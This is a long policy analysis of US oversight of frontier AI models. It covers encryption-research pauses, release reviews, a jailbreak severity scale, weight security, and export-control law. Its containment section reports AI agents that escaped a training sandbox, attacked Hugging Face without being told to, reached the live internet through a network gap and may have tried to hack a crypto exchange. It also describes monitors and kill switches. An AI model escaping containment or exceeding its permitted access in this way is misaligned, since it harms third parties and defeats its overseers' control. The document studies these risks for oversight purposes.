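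A first look would help the NSA warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but the agency also breaks foreign codes. If it learned of a weakness before anyone else, it could use the weakness against other countries until they found out about it, which would give it a reason to delay warning everyone else. The companies' current voluntary reporting to the government creates the same conflict, but a company can still press for disclosure, as these two apparently did.

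Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has historically controlled exports of cryptography.

### What the NSA denied

On December 8, the NSA said in a statement to Axios that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign intelligence services that target "their models, research, and people". The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026), another Reuters story, said the agency did not immediately answer a request for further comment.

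This denial is narrower than it first appears. The NSA could ask three companies to pause one kind of mathematics and still believe it was not slowing technology as a whole, especially if it thought the pause made their other work safer. DiMolfetta noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. If it had not, it could easily have said so. The statement therefore does little to weaken the reports about encryption research, and it does not address the proposed rules.

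### The models that officials reportedly rejected

VandeHei's other claim has much less support. The December 6 article reported that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and called the NSA's scrutiny something like a "secret regulatory regime". VandeHei had spent the week travelling between Washington and San Francisco but cited no source for this claim, not even an anonymous one. The article gives no number, date or reason, and does not explain what officials did to reject a model.

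VandeHei's "several" may include cases that are already public, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case the claim adds little. But the same passage is about unreleased models that the NSA examines "more thoroughly than publicly known", which suggests that there were others.

Claude Mythos 5.1 is a possible example. When Anthropic released it in September, only a set of American organisations could use it, and the company said it was coordinating with the government to expand access. Officials therefore had some influence over who got the model and when, but that does not mean they had rejected an earlier version.

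Officials have partly confirmed that they review models before release. In August, the NSA's deputy director said publicly that the agency wanted access to every new frontier model. In September, an unnamed senior official told Politico that the administration had a policy of reviewing each one before American companies shared it with partners. But in July, a White House official had said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". If the administration has since rejected a model, either that is no longer true or the company formally made the decision after officials objected.

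No developer has confirmed that the government rejected one of its models. The reports by Reuters and the New York Times are about research, not releases, and the NSA's statement of December 8 did not mention rejected models. VandeHei's claim is plausible, since the article's account of the encryption pause fits the other reporting and its author approves of the NSA's actions. But without a named model or a second source, the claim is too vague to count as another case alongside Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

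### The request about British testers

Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on September 25, so this request has better support than the claim about rejected models.

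The senior official gave two reasons. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and it expected to go first "because they're American companies". Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the official as saying this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI had nonetheless tested the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their public releases in the summer. The policy may have allowed this once American testers had finished, or officials may have applied it more strictly from September.

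The first reason makes sense for a model that can find flaws in government networks, because American agencies could use the extra time to patch those flaws. It is less clear why British testers posed a greater risk than the American organisations that already had Mythos 5.1. UK AISI is part of an allied government and exists to find weaknesses in these models. The testers had lost control of some AI agents in July, which might have made officials nervous, but the official did not mention that incident.

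Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to the institute, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had "declined" to submit a model. If the White House had asked Anthropic to withhold it, "declined" overstates the company's responsibility. It isn't known whether OpenAI withheld anything, and the company did not comment.

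The delay was a disadvantage for American users too. UK AISI had received more credit than CAISI for finding flaws in that summer's models, so a developer that launches without British testing may leave more flaws for customers or attackers to find.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied the administration to restore access. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that he had succeeded and that UK AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called this a big win for Britain. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Because the new terms are not public, it is unclear whether American officials still insist on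 testing models first. It is also unclear whether UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

Narayan did not publicly soften Britain's position in return. The minister prepared a speech for October 12 arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, whereas Trump had argued that American developers should largely do so. Narayan also planned stricter rules for how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches.

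### How the three kinds of request differ

| | Encryption research | Unreleased models | British testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | What a company may try to discover | Whether or when customers get a model | Which ally may examine a model |
| Who reportedly acted | The NSA | The administration, with the NSA examining models | ONCD |
| Evidence | Unnamed sources at several news organisations | One article that cites no source for the claim | Unnamed American sources and a British official |
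| What the companies did | Three reportedly paused work | Unknown | Anthropic withheld at least one model |
| How it ended | No end reported | Unknown | Officials reportedly reversed it by October 11 |

The request about British testers probably ended quickly because the British government knew what it had lost. UK AISI had expected to test the model, and a minister could complain to the White House. People who lose from a research pause can't complain so easily, because they often don't know what they lost. A hospital, for example, doesn't know that without the pause a company might have found a flaw in the hospital's encryption in November.

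The research request is also the most intrusive. A developer can keep improving a model while its release is delayed, but if it stops an area of research, it may not learn what its own models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic said they test models' cryptographic abilities partly to learn this before release. A pause that covered such tests would make it harder to decide whether a model was safe to release.

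### Whether quiet cooperation makes people safer

Secrecy gave the government and the companies several months to prepare. If they had announced in the summer that AI was close to weakening common encryption, criminals and foreign governments would have learned that the approach was promising, and most defenders would have had no plan to respond. The NSA used some of the time to prepare specific guidance, and VandeHei reported that all three companies welcomed it. A private request was also quicker than a formal rule, and it may have left less research for China to steal.

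This is a stronger argument for keeping a discovery secret than for stopping the search. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. If Chinese researchers had worked on the same problems throughout, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead on those figures. But the 90-day estimate is for AI in general, and the gap in code-breaking could be larger or smaller.

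Green's argument from July also counts against a broad pause. The world is about to rely on post-quantum algorithms that have had less testing than the ones they replace. If the companies also stop attacking the new algorithms, a flaw might go unnoticed until after banks and governments have switched to them. A narrower request could restrict attacks on encryption in current use and leave researchers free to test its replacements. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the NSA made that distinction.

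Such mistakes are difficult to correct because no request has been published. Congress can't easily ask whether the pause is too broad, and a researcher who loses a project has no decision to appeal. Smaller AI companies may not know that the NSA considers some of their work dangerous. The joint statement shows that companies can reveal a discovery without revealing how they made it. The government could likewise publish the scope of a pause and a date for reviewing it. This would give a foreign spy little help now that the pause has been widely reported.

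### Clayton's task force

The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that Trump announced on October 4, could set such rules. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that he announced it after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies. The force will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

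Accounts of the task force's leadership vary slightly. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Clayton would head it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Carter, 2026) added Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

Trump did not say what powers the force would have beyond its coordinating role, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) found no details about oversight. The force may not need many powers of its own, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and the Federal Trade Commission can already take companies to court. VandeHei inferred that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, but Trump has not given that reason.

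On October 9, the force went beyond coordination with its first known demand, that developers report security incidents involving their models. Reuters' report on the announcement mentions no law behind this requirement and no penalty for ignoring it.

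## What developers are expected to secure by themselves

Officials have left most security work to developers. Developers have to notice security incidents themselves before they can report them to the Super Intelligence Force. In the 2026 cases, agencies told a company what worried them or tested its model for a few weeks, but the company had to find most of the weaknesses, fix them and watch for misuse after the release.

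In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, OpenAI asks governments to require AI developers, and the companies that host or sell access to models, to secure the systems they control. Developers would have to stop customers from misusing a model, stop thieves from copying it, and keep it contained during training.

### A scale for jailbreaks

No developer expects to block every jailbreak, so developers must decide which to fix first. During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's bypass was. Anthropic then began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

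The draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
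- Breadth is how many targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Capability gain matters most, because a zero there ends the scoring at CJS-0. The scorer can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or because the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak.

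Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which was made public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if the developer fixes nothing.

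Another scale, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, runs from 0 to 10 and bases 40% of the score on how many companies and models a technique works against. It suits someone who wants to know how widespread a problem is, while Anthropic's scale is more useful for deciding whether a particular model has become more dangerous than what attackers can already use.

### Rating the Fable 5 bypass

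Amazon's report is still secret, but enough is public for a rough rating on Anthropic's criteria.

| Criterion | Rating on the published facts | Why a cautious official could rate it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None: weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit demonstration | The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, which was capable of much more |
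| Breadth | Low: the technique exposed several vulnerabilities but produced exploit code for only one | In 2025, government testers turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low to medium: the code would save an attacker some work but was only a demonstration | The researchers reportedly asked everyday security questions, so the technique may take little skill |
| Discoverability | Low: Amazon reported the technique privately | Amazon found it within two days of the launch, so others might have too |

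If the first rating is right, the scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0. But if an official gave it even one point for capability gain, the other three criteria would count, and the case for higher ratings is stronger on those. Katie Moussouris's point that defenders ask the same sort of questions every day could then count against Anthropic, since a technique made of ordinary questions is easy to find and use. Officials who believed that a Chinese-linked group already had the bypass would also score it high for discoverability.

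Officials could also argue from Anthropic's own list of what Fable 5 should block. The list classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk, but developing exploits as high-risk work that the classifiers should stop. The bypass produced one piece of exploit code, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that the bypass reached only the safety margin. Anthropic could answer that the code doesn't help an attacker much, because Claude Haiku 4.5 can also write it.

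The scale would not have ended the June dispute, but it might have focused it on something both sides could test, namely whether the technique could get anything out of Fable 5 that weaker models couldn't provide. CAISI could have spent a few days testing this.

Anthropic still calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. The draft doesn't specify who decides a jailbreak's score when a company and a government disagree.

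### Who checks the safeguards

Before a release, government testers and private red teams can attack the safeguards, but they do far less of this work than the developer. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more computing time than any outside tester is likely to have. After a release, anyone can attack the safeguards, and Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that passes reports of security flaws to companies. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night.

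Outsiders have much more difficulty checking whether a developer notices misuse. A researcher can show that a jailbreak works but can't see whether criminals are using it, because only the company has the records of its customers' conversations. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse across several accounts at once, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news site's summary of the company's November safety document. The threat reports that Anthropic has promised to share with the government cover only the misuse the company caught, so officials can't learn from them how much it missed.

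### Protecting weights from theft

Safeguards can't stop a thief who has the model's weights. The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a data centre, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

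| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

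Besides using good software, a company aiming for the highest security levels might have to keep the weights on isolated machines, limit how much data can leave the building, and vet everyone who can get near the weights. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Most large developers have since published some kind of commitment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies and lists protecting model weights among their common elements. In the versions compared, Google DeepMind's policy recommended RAND's SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with cyberattacks and SL4 for one that could automate AI research. Anthropic's policy aimed to stop criminal gangs and corporate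 spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically.

Both versions date from 2025, before Mythos, so they may understate what the companies do now. They also describe the companies' aims, so they don't show whether a determined attacker would get in. Lutnick imposed the June controls to keep Anthropic's models from foreign military intelligence, but the published terms for lifting those controls don't set a minimum security level for the weights.

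European law is more demanding on paper. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them adequately against cyberattack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company protects the models the act covers, and a European regulator can ask whether OpenAI meets the legal standard. That document overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI sets its own standards. These sometimes go beyond what the law requires, but OpenAI can revise them when it likes.

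### The NSA's help against foreign spies

The NSA is well placed to help with SL4 and SL5, since it knows how state hackers work. The agency didn't name the companies or say what it was doing for them in its December 8 statement about protecting AI companies from foreign spies, which Lotz reported. It might be sharing intelligence about planned attacks, testing the companies' networks or helping to vet their staff.

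The statement is also weak evidence of anything new. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), it appeared to be a reply to reports about limits on cryptography research. The NSA therefore had a reason to stress the help it gives.

Better protection for weights would leave two other kinds of theft possible. The first is the theft of research. A company may notice somebody copying weights because the file is so large, but an employee can leave with a promising idea in their head. That makes people a bigger part of the problem, and Lotz mentioned human threats as well as cyber ones. The second is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires only ordinary customer access, so the developer has to detect it in the same records it searches for misuse.

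Nobody outside the companies and the government can check how well this cooperation works. The government could at least say which security level it expects of a covered frontier model, and whether anyone has tested a developer against that level, without revealing how the developer's defences work.

### When models got out during training

Developers train and test new models in sandboxes, which are computer environments that limit what a model can reach. A sandbox matters most for a model that is good at hacking and hasn't finished its safety training.

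In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox during an internal test of their hacking abilities, with some safeguards reduced. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of AI agents found a way out of the sandbox and hundreds took part in the attack.

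OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and added new controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) described stronger isolation from the internet and wider monitoring of what models do in training. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. If it detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

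A month later, on September 20, another agent reached the internet during a search task that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later.

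Even so, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert fell under the August rule, that was much too slow. The incident caused little known harm, but a model attacking a hospital could cause a lot of harm in two hours.

OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, by its own account from September 20 to October 1. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 24, after the company had tightened security and barred internet access.

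OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the safety document of November 18, sets out the controls that now apply from training to release:

- Frontier models train without a live internet connection, behind several separate barriers.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through those barriers, so that staff can find gaps first.
- Automated systems monitor all use of frontier models in research, and stop the work if a model reaches the internet.
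- Staff can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of giving the order, whether or not the researcher's own program has an off switch.
- A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before its release.

The central off switch deals most directly with what went wrong in September, though it saves time only after somebody decides to use it. Repeated attacks by OpenAI's own models are a sensible way to look for gaps that people would miss, but they depend on the models attacking as effectively in a test as they would in a real escape, which is hard to verify.

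Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed cases in which models under test got into real organisations' systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Who checks containment

The July attack got more outside scrutiny than most. OpenAI investigated it with help from the security company CrowdStrike. The AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research also published their own reports, which came after the damage and covered only that attack.

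Outsiders sometimes find evidence without being asked. Transluce, an independent research firm, said in September that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI hadn't replied to Kahn's questions when his article came out, so it is unclear whether the company already knew. An outside firm can see only the traces that an agent leaves on the public internet, so it would miss an escape that stays inside the developer's network.

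Government testing would probably have come too late for either incident. Trump's June order offers access when most of the training is over. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so officials had no release to delay. OpenAI presented both of its pauses as its own decisions.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. If staff disagree about whether to publish an incident, the group decides. These checks constrain an individual researcher who wants to proceed more than they constrain the company as a whole, because everyone involved has a duty to the company.

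### The case for letting developers check themselves

Developers know their own models and networks far better than any agency. They have the records, staff and computing power, and they can fix a flaw the day they find it. When CAISI and UK AISI found serious weaknesses in 2025, they relied heavily on information from the companies. Without that help, a government inspector at OpenAI in September would probably not have found the gap in its network restrictions.

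Companies also sometimes judge their own models strictly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI could have interpreted the evidence more generously, and the rating meant more safeguards and probably more delay. OpenAI says stronger security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

But a developer can know its system better than anyone else and still not know it well. On July 4, a service that the agents were exploiting broke down, and OpenAI's staff began treating the breakdown as a security incident the next day. Yet Kahn reported that the company did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until July 20. After the new controls in August, OpenAI was again wrong about whether its models could reach the internet, although it had more information than anyone else both times.

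Commercial pressure makes such mistakes more likely. Monitoring that takes an extra fifth of computing power reduces profits, and a paused training run gives competitors time to catch up. Even a manager acting in good faith can easily find a reason to treat an ambiguous result as good enough when a launch date is near. Anthropic had a similar conflict of interest when it designed a scale that, by its own test results, would give a score of zero to the bypass that took its product offline. The scale may still be good, but someone other than Anthropic should do the scoring.

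The strongest argument for self-checking supports having developers look for weaknesses in their own models, but the strongest objection is to letting them decide whether the search was good enough. Different people can do these two jobs, as in aviation and nuclear power, where the company writes a safety case and a regulator judges it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier training of this kind continues. It treated full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

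The useful questions for a reviewer of OpenAI's safety case in August were what evidence showed that a model couldn't reach the internet, and whether anyone had recently tried to prove otherwise. A reviewer could have asked these without understanding the network better than its engineers, and an outsider could have asked them with no launch date in mind. Checking the answers would have taken skilled staff and access to OpenAI's systems. CAISI couldn't afford to do that for several companies at once. Private groups such as METR could do some of it, but only if the developer gives them access.

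## Legal limits on orders and informal requests

No court has ruled on whether the executive branch may delay the release of an AI model. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation but not over the export-control letter, and OpenAI did not challenge the request to limit GPT-5.6. A company can challenge an order more easily than a request because an order provides a document and a stated legal basis to contest, but Congress has made export-control orders unusually hard to challenge.

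### Court review of export controls

Most federal agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It usually requires them to take public comments before they issue a rule. It also lets judges strike down decisions that are unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", which generally includes decisions the agency can't give a sensible reason for.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts most export-control work from the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Anthropic therefore couldn't have asked a judge to decide under the APA whether Lutnick had good enough reasons for the June 12 letter.

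A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted "ultra vires", meaning beyond their legal powers. Judge Katsas, who also wrote the D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic, explained in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) that an ultra vires claim offers little. Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist over forced labour. The company argued that the 2018 act allowed blacklisting for threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses.

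The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, holding that a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the law is not enough, and judges defer even more when national security is involved. The court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that rarely works. The Supreme Court repeated the comparison in another case in 2025.

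The difference between the two standards can decide a case. *Contrary to National Security*, an article in a Columbia law journal, discusses a case in which FedEx objected that Commerce could penalise it for unknowingly carrying restricted goods. FedEx lost its ultra vires claim but might have done better under the APA.

Some scholars expect judges to become stricter. Georgetown law professor Donohue (2026) finds that courts have become less willing to defer on national security. Donohue links this to *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Moloney (2025) worries that this trend threatens the Bureau of Industry and Security, which relies on broad terms such as "national security". But the Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA, so it may not help companies much if they can't use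 the APA.

### Whether using a model is an export

The June letter also raised the question of whether export law applies at all. When a Canadian lawyer sends a question to a computer in the United States and gets an answer, it isn't obvious that anything has been exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered three things that Commerce might be trying to control.

The model's weights fit the law best, since giving them to a foreign employee would probably count as releasing technology. But customers never receive the weights, so a rule about weights would affect only Anthropic's staff.

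The model's answers might also qualify as technology, which the export regulations define to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. A working exploit could be such information. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers, and Mayer Brown pointed out that the letter did not identify which controlled items the models were needed for.

That leaves the use of the model, which Commerce had long treated as outside export control. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power over the internet was a service, because the provider sent the user no software or technology. It added that providers did not have to ask about users' nationality, the check Anthropic couldn't carry out in June. The Bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to customers who run a program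 on an American server without downloading it. But it warned that such cases might involve an export of technology, which leaves some room for the argument about the model's answers.

Commerce could reply that access to a model can amount to getting a copy, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. Engineers can work backwards from object code to source code with enough effort, yet the regulations don't treat that possibility as a release.

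This comparison works well for a law firm that uses Fable 5 to draft contracts, but it is less convincing for a foreign laboratory that sends millions of questions to copy the model, a practice called distillation. Distillation would therefore be a much better reason to restrict suspected copiers than to restrict every foreign national.

Members of Congress also seem to have thought Commerce lacked this power. On January 12 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote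 Access Security Act* (2026).

This history is good evidence of what legislators believed, but it would carry little weight in court. The Chinese textile company had also cited a pending bill, and the D.C. Circuit replied that a bill Congress hasn't enacted can't create a clear and mandatory limit. The 2009 and 2014 opinions have a similar weakness. In an APA case, Commerce would have to explain why it had changed its position, but the D.C. Circuit doubted that even violating its own regulations would make an agency's action ultra vires.

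A challenge based on procedure might have a better chance. The 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that the government has identified through a process that includes several departments and public comment. Kessler told Congress that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter. Commerce could answer that in 2018 it asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, and a judge would have to decide whether that was enough for a model released eight years later.

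Even if that argument succeeded, it would not affect Lutnick's other legal basis, the regulation about military intelligence, which doesn't require such a process. The letter covered the whole world, although that regulation concerns listed countries. But going beyond those countries would be a breach of a regulation, which is the hardest kind of error to challenge.

Treasury's sanctions powers might not have been a better basis. They already cover some cloud services for Russia, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", and a model's answers might qualify.

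### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, had developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

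Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, and no court ruled on the question it raised. One of Legion's lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Export cases often end without a decision on the merits because courts usually won't decide a dispute that no longer affects anyone. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal about export licences after the State Department agreed to process the applications at issue. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023), the government similarly argued that a dispute over computer files for 3-D printed guns was moot because the State Department had stopped regulating their export.

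Legion might have been able to keep its case alive. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government can't end a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct unless it shows that it isn't likely to resume it. Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to bring the controls back. But Legion was a small company, and once its software was working again, it had little reason to pay to litigate the question.

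### The Defense Production Act

The government could also issue orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets it put its purchase orders ahead of other customers', allocate scarce supplies and demand information from industry. In October 2023, President Biden used the act to require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their red teams found.

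Developers had to report to the government but did not need its approval, and Trump revoked the reporting requirement in January 2025. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, but the government did not invoke it that year. An official might try to interpret the act's power to allocate supplies as a power to decide who gets a model. Congress wrote the law mainly to get things produced, so using it to withhold a model would be new.

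### What the encryption cases decided

In the 1990s the government used export licences to influence the design of encryption software. It classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and the NSA advised on which products were safe to approve. In 1992 the software industry negotiated a compromise with the agency, which agreed to quick approval for certain products if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

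A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys a second can test them all in 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would take 2⁸⁸ times as long. Netscape offered a 128-bit version of its browser in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days with borrowed computers. Many servers kept accepting export-grade encryption long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit it.

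Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and officials said he needed a licence. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and later ruled that the licensing rules were unconstitutional.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning that they stopped speech before it happened. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for their decisions and provided no review by a judge. The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as speech.

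The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. They never did, because the government relaxed the rules first. The case went back to the trial judge, who dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. The trial judge's earlier rulings don't bind other courts.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on a course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government has more room to regulate code than ordinary writing because code makes computers do things. The government had just changed the export rules, so the court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding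 whether they were lawful. The ruling on source code is still binding in the Sixth Circuit's four states.

Under the relaxed rules of January 2000, companies could sell consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time review. Anyone could publish source code online after notifying the government. American companies had long complained that they were losing business to foreign competitors, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason for the change.

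### How far the reasoning reaches a hosted model

Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code that other people could read, and the courts protected source code mainly because people can read it as an explanation of ideas. That reason doesn't apply to access to a hosted model. Fable 5's users never see its code or weights, and even an expert can't read a model's weights as an explanation of an idea.

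Users receive text, which looks much more like speech, but it isn't settled whose speech it is or whether it counts as speech at all. In a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. A company in Anthropic's position could make the same argument for its customers.

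If a judge accepted that speech was involved, they could easily find the same faults in the June letter that the *Bernstein* panel found. Lutnick gave no standard for approval, and Congress had largely removed judicial review. Under *Junger*, the government would also have to show that it had not restricted much more speech than necessary. It would struggle to explain why keeping a model from Russian military intelligence required cutting off Canadians who wrote software for lawyers.

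The security argument is stronger than it was in the 1990s, though. Once somebody posted an encryption program online, foreigners could copy it, so the controls did little good. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only for goods with physical chokepoints, but the developer's servers are a similar chokepoint for a hosted model. Anthropic's shutdown within hours of the letter shows that an order can work, at least until someone steals or copies the model.

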